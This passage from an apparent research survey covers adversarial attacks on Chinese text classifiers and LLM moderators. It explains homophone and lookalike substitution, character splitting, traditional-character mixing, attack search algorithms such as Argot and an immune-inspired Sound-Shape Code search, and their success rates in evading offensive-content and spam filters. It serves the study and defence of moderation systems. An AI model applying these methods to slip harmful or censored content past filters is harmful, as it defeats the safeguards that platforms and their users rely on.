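To replace a word, the program collects all characters that share a syllable with each of its characters, in any tone. It scores each candidate by how common it is among characters with that syllable, so one that is more common than 90 per cent of them scores 90. The program then forms the possible combinations, adds up the scores, keeps the 20 highest and picks one of them at random. This excludes archaic characters that readers would not know. If the word has four or five characters, the program uses only the first or last part of the substitute, because a long string of characters is so rare that a filter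 could block all its homophones without blocking unrelated posts.

The researchers applied the program to 608 posts that Weibo had removed and paid 22 people who read Chinese to interpret the results, with three readers for each post. They told the readers that homophones had replaced some words. Readers reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts, most of the three readers reported none.

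Their guesses at the missing words were much less accurate. Readers recovered every original word in about 30 per cent of the readings and at least half of the words in about 60 per cent, although the scoring accepted partial matches. Some of the posts were years old and out of context, so followers of the original accounts would probably have done better. But as with the WeChat descriptions that AdvChar altered, readers may grasp the topic and miss a detail, so studies that measure only whether readers find a text clear overstate how much of its meaning has survived.

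Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also posted the original and altered versions on Weibo from 12 new accounts. Of the posts that became visible, 41 per cent of each kind had disappeared within 48 hours. Among the posts that Weibo deleted individually, the altered ones lasted 3.9 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. The average for the originals is based on only 31 posts, so the threefold difference is approximate. Weibo used human reviewers as well as keyword matching, and homophones seem to have delayed removal without preventing it.

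Adding every homophone to the filter's list would have flagged too many innocent posts. From the 11.7 million posts, the researchers estimated that the substitutes for one listed word would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day, which would take human reviewers more than 15 hours to check at 50 posts a minute. For all 422 words in the study, the estimate comes to nearly 20 million posts a day, a fifth of Weibo's traffic at the time. That total is probably too high because it counts a post twice if it matches the substitutes for two words, but even a small part of it would make a list of homophones unusable. A classifier that reads the whole sentence has a better chance of telling a disguised word from an innocent string.

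### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

If homophone errors are common in everyday writing, a classifier has to handle them even when no one is attacking it. READIN measures how badly ordinary errors affect a model. Its test sets come from four existing Chinese tasks: deciding whether two customer questions mean the same thing, answering questions about a passage, turning a question into a database query, and translating news into English. Si and colleagues had people re-enter the test sentences, once by keyboard and once by voice, and left the training data clean.

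For the keyboard version, three people retyped each sentence, each with a different pinyin program. They had to type about 40 characters a minute and could not go back to correct mistakes. For the spoken version, ten speakers from different parts of China, aged 32 to 64, read the sentences into their phones in Mandarin, with their own accents and ordinary background noise. Commercial speech recognition software turned the recordings into text. Retyping changed 17 to 19 per cent of the characters on average and dictation 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task.

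| Task | Clean | Retyped | Dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising two questions with the same meaning (accuracy, %) | 78.9 | 42.8 | 27.8 |
| Recognising two questions with different meanings (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 81.9 | 87.8 |
| Answering questions about a passage (exact answers, %) | 69.8 | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| Writing database queries (exact matches, %) | 44.9 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| Translation (BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with a human translation) | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

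The first three rows are for RoBERTa-wwm, a Chinese model of the BERT family, and the last two are for specialised models. Typing errors raised accuracy on questions with different meanings, but comparison with the row above shows that this was not a real improvement. Si and colleagues explain that the model relies on shared words as a sign that two questions mean the same. Errors reduce the overlap, so the model predicts "different" more often, which is correct for pairs that do differ. Errors could therefore have raised the model's accuracy on a test set with mostly different pairs.

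READIN also shows how accidental errors can come to resemble an attack. On passage questions, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on the retyped text than on the clean text. The loss grew to 23 points when a question counted as answered only if the model got it right in all three retyped versions. This stricter measure in effect picks the most damaging of three accidental variants for each question, which is a very small version of Argot's search.

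Programs make different errors from people. Si and colleagues paired 160 retyped sentences with versions in which a program had swapped characters for random homophones, and asked two people which looked more like real user input. The two chose the retyped sentence 87.5 per cent of the time. When typists make a mistake, they usually enter the wrong whole word, such as 历程 (*lìchéng*, "course") for 里程 (*lǐchéng*, "mileage"), because the keyboard offers whole words. A program that changes one character at a time tends to leave half of a familiar word next to a character that does not belong there.

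Training on random homophones therefore gave mixed protection against real typing errors. Si and colleagues doubled the training data by adding such examples, and RoBERTa-wwm's accuracy on retyped questions with the same meaning rose from 42.8 to 48.3 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 53.0 per cent on retyped passage questions and from 69.8 to 59.3 per cent on clean ones. A BERT model that reads pinyin gained more from the same training, which suggests that the extra examples help most when the model's input includes the pronunciation the two characters share.

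### Large language models and disguised insults

Large language models are much bigger than the READIN models and were trained on far more text, including jokes, abbreviations and typing errors, so one might expect them to recognise homophones as easily as people do. Researchers have tested this mainly on offensive posts, whose writers have a reason to disguise their words.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, took 4,582 sentences from social media, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30 per cent of the characters with homophones from a dictionary. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three smaller open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mistral-7B. The open models had extra training on another set of offensive texts. Xiao and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless texts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For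 offensive texts, precision is the share of flagged texts that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive texts that the model flags.

With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.796 to 0.727. The open models, which started at about 0.69 or 0.70, lost only 0.02 to 0.03. The study also reports a score of 0.003 for a simple word list on the altered sentences. That figure must be wrong or use a different measure, because a filter that flagged nothing would get a macro F1 of about 0.33 on a balanced set.

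Yang and colleagues found much larger drops. They started from about 2,500 offensive sentences, used GPT-4o-mini to find the words that made each one offensive, and altered those words. Their dataset has a separate version of the sentences for each kind of change. For four of their nine models, the table gives the percentage of offensive sentences each one flagged when the instructions were in Chinese.

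| Model | Original | Full pinyin | Initials only | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 80.7 | 57.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 74.5 | 41.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 |

The choice of words to replace probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Xiao and colleagues changed whichever words were in the homophone dictionary, so they might have altered a verb and left the insult beside it unchanged. The language of the instructions also matters. When Yang and colleagues gave the same task in English, GPT-4o flagged only 20.9 per cent of the homophone sentences instead of 49.0. Neither study searched for the substitutes that most reduced each model's accuracy, as Argot would, so a determined attacker could expect a higher success rate.

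Full pinyin hardly protects the writer, and GPT-4o and Qwen-turbo flagged it more often than the original. The models can evidently read pinyin, and a word in Latin letters within a Chinese sentence may itself suggest that the writer is hiding something. A homophone doesn't raise this suspicion because it is an ordinary character used in other words.

Posts by real users show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues built the dataset PCR-ToxiCN from 500 posts on the social network RedNote (Xiaohongshu), all containing words respelled by sound. Three native speakers labelled half of them offensive. The harmless half consists mostly of wordplay and typing errors, so a model cannot score well by flagging every odd spelling.

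Guo and colleagues sort the posts into four surface forms. For a mild word such as 救命 (*jiùmìng*, "help!"), a writer may use other characters (旧明, *jiùmíng*), Latin letters (*jiuming*), a numeral (9命, since nine is *jiǔ*) or a mixture (9明). Of the 500 posts, 352 use other characters, 87 use letters, 32 use numerals and 29 use a mixture.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest F1 for the offensive class, 0.672. The 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.597, wrongly flagging only 6 of the 250 harmless posts but missing 141 of the 250 offensive ones. By surface form, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.574 on characters, 0.741 on numerals, 0.875 on mixtures and 0.891 on letters. There were so few numeral and mixed posts that a few different answers would change those scores a lot. The gap between characters and letters is based on more posts and appears in every model for which Guo and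 colleagues give a breakdown.

Telling models to reason step by step made them worse at this task. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.533, and the other four models that Guo and colleagues tested this way also scored lower. One offensive post reads literally as "this building is sheltered from the wind". In its written reasoning, GPT-4o called the post a plain statement with no homophones. The extra steps made its argument about the literal meaning more orderly but did not lead it to consider how the sentence sounds.

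### Adding pronunciation to the prompt

If a model does not infer how the text is pronounced, the prompt can include the pinyin. Xiao et al. and Guo et al. tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

Xiao and colleagues report that pinyin reduced performance in all models, but their results support this only for the three open ones, whose scores on homophone sentences fell by about 0.02 to 0.03 when the instructions were in Chinese. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.727 to 0.741, a gain too small to mean much. In another part of the experiment, the prompt contained only toneless pinyin, so the original and altered sentences should have looked identical. The open models scored the same on both, but GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.018 with Chinese instructions and 0.029 with English ones, which suggests that its scores vary by about that much from run to run.

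Guo and colleagues found larger gains on the RedNote posts. They gave each model the original text and its toneless pinyin and asked it to consider both. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.651, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 0.627 to 0.668. GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive posts and wrongly flagged 3 more harmless ones, but it still missed half of the offensive posts.

The two results are compatible if Xiao and colleagues' claim applies only to small models. An LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned enough pinyin to benefit, and a second version of the sentence may distract it. Toneless pinyin is also of limited help to any model. It makes *mǎi* and *mài* identical, but *zhong* and *zong* remain different strings, so the model must still have learned that writers exchange those sounds.

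A few examples in the prompt can raise detection much more, but they can also raise false alarms. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten examples of offensive words reduced to initials, its detection rate rose from 50.5 to 92.5 per cent, while false alarms on harmless text rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent. When they used ten examples to fine-tune the model instead, detection reached 98.6 per cent, but it also flagged 30.6 per cent of harmless texts. Native speakers who checked the fine-tuned model's explanations found that it had misread about 63 per cent of the abbreviations, so it had learned to flag initials, often without learning what they stood for.

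### Newer models

*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (a preview version) and the small open model Qwen3-8B. The test sentences express hostility without obvious insults. The next table gives the percentage of them that each model labelled safe, before and after a program replaced some characters with homophones.

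| Model | Sentences without respelling | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 53.0 |

Kang and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they include the offensive sentences that the model would have missed anyway. The homophones raised the miss rate by less than 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, about 6 for Claude and 8 for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is approximate. The researchers kept only rewritten sentences that still counted as toxic, so the two columns may cover slightly different texts.

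Averaged over the four models, the miss rate was 64.1 per cent without respelling, 68.1 per cent with homophones, 65.0 per cent with neighbouring characters swapped, 65.2 per cent with traditional characters mixed in and 63.6 per cent with words replaced by emoji. The paper's commentary describes traditional characters as the most effective change against Qwen3-8B, but in its results homophones were the most effective, by more than 6 points.

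These small increases do not prove that newer models have become better at recognizing homophones. If a model already misses two thirds of the sentences, homophones can't make it miss many more, and the meaning of an indirect sentence may not depend on any single word that a homophone could disguise. A fairer test would give GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries plainly worded insults with and without homophones, as Yang and colleagues did with models from 2024 and early 2025.

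## Replacing or splitting Chinese characters by their shape

Writers can disguise a Chinese word by replacing a character with one that looks similar, writing the parts of a character separately, or using an older form of it. For example, 堵博 can stand in for 赌博 ("gambling") because 堵 ("to block up") has the same right side as 赌 and differs only on the left. These two characters also sound alike, whereas writing 南吃 for 难吃 relies only on sound.

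### How characters are put together

Most Chinese characters combine components in one of a few layouts. In 赌, the components 贝 ("shell", a sign of money) and 者 are side by side. In 煮 ("to boil"), 者 sits on top of 灬, a form of "fire". In 国 ("country"), the frame 囗 encloses 玉, and in 近 ("near"), 辶 wraps around the left and bottom of 斤. Some components can be divided further. The right side of 树 ("tree") is 对, which divides into 又 and 寸.

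Ideographic description sequences record a character's structure as text, with a symbol for the layout followed by the components. For example, 赌 is written as ⿰贝者 and 煮 as ⿱者灬. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) describes the notation as a tree, with layouts at the branching points and reusable components at the ends.

者 is the sound component in many characters, as 唐 is in 糖, so replacing the component beside it often gives another real character. It forms 堵 with 土 ("earth"), 睹 ("to see") with 目 ("eye"), and 猪 ("pig") with 犭, a sign for animals. 堵 and 睹 are pronounced *dǔ*, like 赌, but 猪 is *zhū*. Some lookalikes are therefore also homophones, and a reader who sees 堵 in place of 赌 can use both shape and sound to recognise the intended word.

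An attack that changes the components of a Chinese character has to produce a character that already exists, because a writer can only type characters that have a code point. In English, a writer can type any string of letters, even one that isn't a word.

### Argot's search for lookalikes

Argot finds such characters in three steps. It first splits the original character into components using an open-source table. It then creates candidates by replacing each component with every other one on its list, deleting each component in turn, and adding each component on the list, and keeps only the candidates that are existing characters. Finally, a neural network scores how much each remaining candidate resembles the original, and Argot uses the highest-scoring one.

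If the list held 500 components, 赌 would give 2 × 499 = 998 replacements, 2 deletions and 500 additions, or 1,500 sets to check. Nearly all fail. The table shows some that pass, with invented scores.

| Change to 贝 + 者 | Result | Similarity to 赌 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 贝 with 土 | 堵 (*dǔ*, "to block up") | 0.94 |
| Replace 贝 with 目 | 睹 (*dǔ*, "to see") | 0.92 |
| Replace 贝 with 犭 | 猪 (*zhū*, "pig") | 0.71 |
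| Replace 者 with 才 | 财 (*cái*, "wealth") | 0.55 |
| Delete 贝 | 者 (*zhě*, "one who") | 0.40 |
| Delete 者 | 贝 (*bèi*, "shell") | 0.20 |

The scores come from a Siamese network, two copies of one convolutional network with identical parameters. Each copy processes a picture of one character, and a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the distance between the two outputs into a score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 16,008 pairs of similar characters from an open-source collection.

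An attacker can prepare the substitutes in advance because generating them doesn't require querying the classifier. But Argot always generates the same lookalike for a given character, so a defender who runs the same program can list them too.

One published example changes 很不错 ("very good") in a product review to 狠不错. 狠 means "ruthless", but it is also pronounced *hěn* and differs from 很 only in its left-hand component. The change caused a character-based CNN to switch the review's label from positive to negative.

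Comparing characters as images gives some odd results, and resemblance can also be measured by strokes. *RoChBert* (2022), a method for making Chinese BERT classifiers more robust, criticises an earlier image-based measure for treating 微 ("tiny") as close to 徵, since both have three parts side by side, but far from 薇, which is 微 with 艹 on top. RoChBert takes candidates from Argot's routine and scores them by their strokes. The resulting network covers 7,707 characters, with 81,108 links for shape and 32,894 for sound.

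*SAN* (2024), a system for reading Chinese text in images, compares two characters' component trees and penalises differences near the top of the trees most heavily, on the grounds that people notice large parts first. It would probably also rate 微 and 薇 as dissimilar, because the parts of 微 sit side by side and those of 薇 are stacked. Attackers and defenders who use only one measure will miss lookalikes that another would find.

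In the extended study of Argot by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, lookalike characters alone fooled the character-based CNN on 80.1 per cent of texts on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for sound-alikes alone. With all five types of change available, however, Argot used sound-alikes most.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that readers can understand text containing lookalikes because of the context, and because many people type with Wubi, a component-based keyboard method that can produce such errors. But most people type by pinyin, so readers should see fewer shape errors than sound errors. The readability ratings in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this: lookalikes scored 3.7 out of 5 and homophones 4.2.

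### An image-based attack and defence for English

Researchers have also used pictures to find lookalikes for English letters. Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, trained a convolutional network to identify 4,378 characters, using 320 pictures of each in different fonts, sizes and rotations. They treated characters as lookalikes if the network's last convolutional layer produced similar values for them. Three volunteers then removed poor matches, which left 697 substitutes for the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, compared with 572 from an older method that compares pictures pixel by pixel.

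The attack gives every character the same probability of being replaced, without searching for important words. A character-based classifier's accuracy on English news articles, encyclopaedia entries and Yelp reviews fell steeply as that probability rose.

As a defence, Liu, Jiang and Wu replaced the classifier's table of embeddings with a second network that computes each embedding from a picture of the character. They also trained the model on altered texts and tested it on lookalikes kept out of the training data. Its accuracy on clean text stayed about the same. It did better under attack than the original, but its accuracy still fell by up to 15 per cent on the Yelp reviews. A simpler defence that used the raw pixels gave comparable results.

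The study leaves Chinese and Korean to future work, and they may be harder to handle. Most English lookalikes come from outside the English alphabet, such as Cyrillic *o*, so a model can safely treat them as the letters they resemble. But a Chinese lookalike can itself be an ordinary character. For example, 堵 resembles 赌 ("gamble") but also appears in 堵车 ("traffic jam"), so a model that treats 堵 as 赌 would misread complaints about traffic as talk about gambling.

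### Splitting a character into its components

Character splitting turns 炸弹 ("bomb") into 火乍弓单, dividing 炸 into 火 and 乍, and 弹 into 弓 and 单. Chinese text on a screen usually runs from left to right, so the halves keep their order and a reader sees two rather wide characters. Splitting 煮 into 者灬 moves the bottom of the character to the right, so Argot splits only left-right characters and partly enclosed ones such as 近.

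Splitting characters makes a text longer, unlike swapping one character for another. With a character tokenizer, 炸弹 is two tokens and 火乍弓单 is four, and the byte count rises from 6 to 12. The model receives embeddings for "fire", "suddenly", "bow" and "single", but none for "explode". Some components, such as 礻 on the left of 神 ("spirit"), are rare as separate characters, so their embeddings are barely trained.

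The added length also makes the perturbation rate ambiguous, so two papers could report different rates for the same text. Splitting 炸弹 in a ten-character sentence alters 2 of the 10 original characters, or 20 per cent, but 4 of the 12 characters in the new sentence, or 33 per cent, come from the attack.

A program that rejoins neighbouring components would undo the attack but would also damage unaltered text. For example, it would turn 女子 ("woman") into 好 ("good").

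*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting and a variant that borrows symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 ("to add") splits into 力口, which the variant writes as カロ, using the Japanese letters *ka* and *ro*. Unicode's NFKC normalization does not change these letters because they are not stylistic variants of the Chinese components.

Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without context and tried to name the original characters. They were right for 99.08 per cent of the split characters and all of the borrowed symbols, but the overall rate of 99.13 per cent implies that only about 30 forms used borrowed symbols. Wang, Wang and colleagues had also chosen the forms by hand and kept only those they found recognisable. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, annotators preferred the borrowed symbols in 148 cases and plain splitting in 20.

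Splitting can go too far. The idiom 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded") is still readable as 小月土又鸟肠, but Wang, Wang and colleagues consider it too hard to recover once the attack also breaks up 肠 and its right-hand side. A model's failure on such a text reveals little, since people fail on it too.

### Mixing simplified and traditional characters

Replacing 乐 ("happy") with its traditional form 樂 changes the code point but keeps the pronunciation and meaning. It preserves more than any other change in this section. Readers in a study by Yang and colleagues rated sentences altered this way 4.5 out of 5, the highest score among the eight changes tested.

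Unicode normalization does not map traditional characters to their simplified forms. Platforms can convert all text to simplified characters, which is easier than converting it to traditional because several traditional characters often share one simplified form. For example, 發 ("to send out") and 髮 ("hair") both become 发, so a program converting 发 to traditional needs context to choose between them. Many characters, including 博 in 赌博, have only one form, so this attack cannot alter them.

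### One code for sound and shape

Argot looks for sound-alikes and lookalikes separately, so its best lookalike may sound quite different from the original character. In *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) search for both at once. They use the Sound-Shape Code, which describes each character with 11 symbols and which other researchers had developed for correcting errors in Chinese text.

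The first four symbols encode the initial, final and tone. The other seven give the layout, the strokes at the four corners and the total number of strokes. 骛 (*wù*, "to gallop after") has the code 5J04218127C, and 鹜 (*wù*, "duck") has 5J04218127E. The codes differ only in the last symbol, because 骛 has 12 strokes and 鹜 has 14.

The program compares two characters' sound codes and shape codes separately, finding the longest run of symbols that each pair shares. Here the run is four out of four for sound and six out of seven for shape. The position of a mismatch matters, because one in the middle of the shape code would leave a run of only three, even though six symbols still matched.

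The search for which words to replace imitates an immune system. It keeps 40 altered versions of a text and scores each one as follows:

S = (1 − P) − 0.5 × ρ

P is the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and ρ is the share of the 40 versions that differ from this one in at most three words. Suppose one version lowers P to 0.40 and 10 of the 40 versions are close to it, so ρ is 0.25. Its score is (1 − 0.40) − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475. A version that lowers P only to 0.45 but has 2 close to it scores (1 − 0.45) − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The program ranks the second, more unusual version higher so that the search doesn't settle too early on one set of changes.

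In each round, the search copies the better half of the versions and makes further random replacements in the copies. It may also overwrite each word in the weaker half with the corresponding word in the best version so far. The search stops when the label changes or after 30 rounds.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared this attack with five others on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using up to six classifiers per dataset. The averages are:

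| Attack | What it substitutes | Success rate (%) | Characters changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (English) | Words with similar embeddings | 74.6 | 21.8 | 3,371 |
| Particle swarm (English) | Words that share units of meaning | 89.9 | 27.0 | 2,931 |
| BERT-Attack (English) | Words that a language model predicts | 69.1 | 19.2 | 76 |
| Argot | Five kinds of change | 94.7 | 14.9 | 221 |
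| Expanding Scope | Characters similar in sound or shape | 95.0 | 17.9 | 164 |
| Sound-Shape Code | Characters similar in both | 97.3 | 12.3 | 3,707 |

The three attacks carried over from English succeeded less often than this one and changed more of the text. Its advantage over Argot was much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points, and it needed almost 17 times as many queries, which a commercial service might notice or refuse.

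The gain over Argot also seems to come from the search rather than the Sound-Shape Code. When Wang, Yang and colleagues kept the code but ranked words by the effect of deleting them, much as Argot does, the success rate against BERT was 87.9 per cent on news and 88.3 per cent on reviews, below Argot's 89.4 and 90.4 per cent. With the immune search, the figures were 93.5 and 96.2 per cent. The evidence that the substitutes are more natural comes mainly from automatic measures of similarity and fluency and from a few examples. In one, 气象台 ("weather station") becomes 乞象台. The character 乞 ("to beg") looks like 气 and differs from it in sound only by tone.

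Texts altered to fool one model fooled others less often. Of 100 news texts altered to fool BERT, 20 also fooled GPT-4, compared with 17 of Argot's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with spam. Of 300 text messages that Argot altered without querying Baidu's filter, 30 per cent got past it.

### A benchmark of altered offensive posts

Wang, Yang and colleagues used a program that chose edits to suit the classifier. Yang and colleagues applied the same fixed changes to all models, so the kinds of change can be compared. They grouped the eight changes by what a reader uses to undo them. Lookalikes, splitting and traditional characters depend on shape, while initials, full pinyin and homophones depend on sound. Shuffled characters and emoji depend on meaning and context.

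Besides the offensive sentences, the dataset contains 2,696 harmless ones. Human annotators judged that GPT-4o-mini had correctly identified the offensive words in 98.6 per cent of cases. The eight changes produced 20,087 altered sentences, in which 28 per cent of the characters were changed on average.

The next table gives the percentage of offensive sentences that each of the nine models flagged when given instructions in Chinese. The last column averages the results for all eight changes, including the three based on sound.

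| Model | Original | Lookalike | Split | Traditional | Shuffled | Emoji | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 76.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 66.5 | 74.2 | 93.7 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 94.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 72.5 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 81.3 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.6 | 56.0 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
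| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 93.1 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 94.9 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 91.1 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 78.9 |

Average detection across the models fell from 86 per cent on the originals to 69 per cent on both lookalikes and split characters, and to 51 per cent on homophones. In this benchmark, shape changes were harder for people to read than homophones and less effective at evading detection.

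Converting the sentences to traditional characters did almost nothing to help them evade detection. With Chinese instructions, seven of the nine models flagged the converted sentences more often than the originals, GPT-4o by 12 points. With English instructions, every model stayed within 3 points of its rate on the originals, so the rise may have more to do with how the models respond to Chinese instructions than with the characters. Models trained on text from Taiwan and Hong Kong have seen both simplified and traditional characters many times, which would explain why the conversion hardly lowers detection.

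Qwen-turbo had by far the highest detection rate for lookalikes, at 85.9 per cent, but its F1 score of 0.64 was slightly below o3-mini's 0.65, so it was probably flagging more harmless posts as well. Its lead also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a shorter Chinese prompt, its detection rate fell to 46.9 per cent, below GPT-4o-mini's 51.8 per cent. A longer, more detailed prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to 34.9 per cent. The wording of the prompt could therefore affect detection more than the disguise does.

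Yang and colleagues then tried to improve detection with examples, as they did for pinyin initials. They also wrote a prompt that tells the model to judge whether a sentence may be offensive, restore any disguised words and then decide. The results for GPT-4o-mini are below. "Misread" is the share of split words that the model interpreted wrongly, according to human checks.

| Method | Split sentences flagged (%) | Emoji sentences flagged (%) | Harmless sentences flagged (%) | Split words misread (%) |
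|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59.0 | 73.5 | 2.7 | not reported |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1 | 88.4 | 4.0 | 73.3 |
| Three-step prompt | 97.3 | 93.9 | 3.2 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98.1 | 95.1 | 30.6 | 74.1 |

The false-alarm rate stayed between 31 and 33 per cent after fine-tuning on 20 or 40 examples. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were offensive and all 100 contained split characters, the fine-tuned model would catch 98 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 of the 9,900 harmless posts. The three-step prompt would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 310. The fine-tuned model's false alarms included a post, written partly in emoji, that admired someone for running five kilometres a day.

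As with initials, the model often flagged split words without identifying them correctly. Given ten examples, it read 犭侯, a split 猴 ("monkey"), as "dog", but still flagged the post, which was an insult. A split word in a harmless post could cause the same mistake. The 3.2 per cent false alarm rate was measured on harmless sentences that the researchers had not altered, so it gives little idea of how often the three-step prompt would wrongly flag people who split characters for fun.

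### Split characters and newer models

*SinoGlyphBench* partly fills this gap, because Wang, Wang and colleagues altered harmless posts as well as harmful ones. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 980 posts with split characters or borrowed symbols. Across 176,916 comparisons between an original post and its altered version, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless or unclear posts that they flagged rose by 4.7 points.

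Accuracy over four categories (hostile, abusive, benign and unclear) fell by 5.0 points, but this understates how often the models' decisions changed. Only 75.7 per cent of the decisions that were correct on the original posts stayed correct. At that rate, a model whose accuracy fell from 60 to 55 per cent would lose about 15 points on posts it had classified correctly and gain about 10 on posts it had got wrong. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, although the researchers used the settings that gave the most repeatable output where they could.

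Altering the words that determine a post's category lowered performance more than altering the words around them, and altering both lowered it the most. This supports the explanation that Yang and colleagues found larger drops than Xiao and colleagues because Yang's group disguised the offensive words themselves. The model had especially great difficulty with borrowed symbols such as カロ when it received the post as text rather than as a picture, although annotators tended to prefer these symbols to split characters.

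The average effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. Some posts came from Yang and colleagues' benchmark and from the RedNote posts that Guo and colleagues collected, so part of the "original" text already contained disguised words. That probably makes the measured effect smaller than it would be for plainly written posts. The annotators also often disagreed about the categories before they discussed them (kappa = 0.333, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), so some of the models' errors are on posts that people had found hard to classify in their original form.

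## Word segmentation as a weak point in Chinese text processing

Written Chinese does not mark word boundaries, so a classifier that works on whole words needs a word segmentation program, or segmenter, to find them first. An attacker who replaces one character may therefore also change where the segmenter places the boundaries around it.

The string 南京市长江大桥 is a textbook example of ambiguous segmentation. It can be split as 南京市|长江大桥, "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge", which is a famous bridge, or as 南京|市长|江大桥, "Jiang Daqiao, mayor of Nanjing", a fictitious person. The pronunciation also depends on the split, since 长 is *cháng* in 长江 ("Yangtze") and *zhǎng* in 市长 ("mayor"). Readers choose the first meaning because they have heard of the bridge, and a segmenter needs some substitute for that knowledge.

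### How a dictionary segmenter chooses its cuts

Jieba, the segmenter that Argot uses, relies on a dictionary that lists how often each word occurs. Jieba looks up every string in the sentence and builds a graph in which each dictionary word is an arrow from the position before its first character to the position after its last. Every route from the start of the sentence to the end is a possible segmentation. A route always exists because any single character counts as a possible word.

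Each word's probability is its count divided by the sum of all counts, and a route's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Route | Word probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 南京市, 长江大桥 | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 南京, 市, 长江大桥 | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 南京市, 长江, 大桥 | 10⁻⁵ × (5 × 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 南京, 市长, 江, 大桥 | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

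Seven characters allow 2⁶ = 64 segmentations, and each further character doubles the number. To avoid comparing them all, jieba works backwards through the sentence and stores the most probable segmentation from each position to the end. From 长, this is 长江大桥, with a probability of 10⁻⁶. From 市, it is 市 followed by 长江大桥, with 10⁻¹⁰. At 南, jieba multiplies the probability of each word that starts there by the stored probability for the rest of the sentence. 南京市 gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹¹ and 南京 gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁴, so jieba chooses 南京市 followed by 长江大桥.

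Each extra word multiplies the product by another small probability, so the method favours a few long words over many short ones. It also gives a word the same probability regardless of the words around it. If 南京市长江大桥 were followed by "attended the meeting", jieba would still segment it as the name of the bridge.

Names and new words missing from the dictionary come out as runs of single characters. Jieba passes these runs to a fallback hidden Markov model, which labels each character as the beginning, middle or end of a word, or as a word by itself. It picks the most probable sequence of labels, based on how often each character takes each label and how often one label follows another. The model can recover some unlisted words, but it can also join characters that do not belong together.

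New words make segmentation harder even without an attacker. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Chinese New Word By Combining Self-encoder and Adversarial Training*, point out that new words directly affect both segmentation and the tasks that follow it, and that specialised fields keep producing them. People also don't always agree on where words begin and end. According to *Adversarial Multi-Criteria Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation* (2017), annotation standards often differ on personal names, so one dataset separates the surname from the given name and another keeps the full name whole. A classifier can thus miss a name because its vocabulary and its segmenter follow different standards. In both titles, "adversarial" refers to a training technique, not an attack.

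### What one changed character does to the cuts

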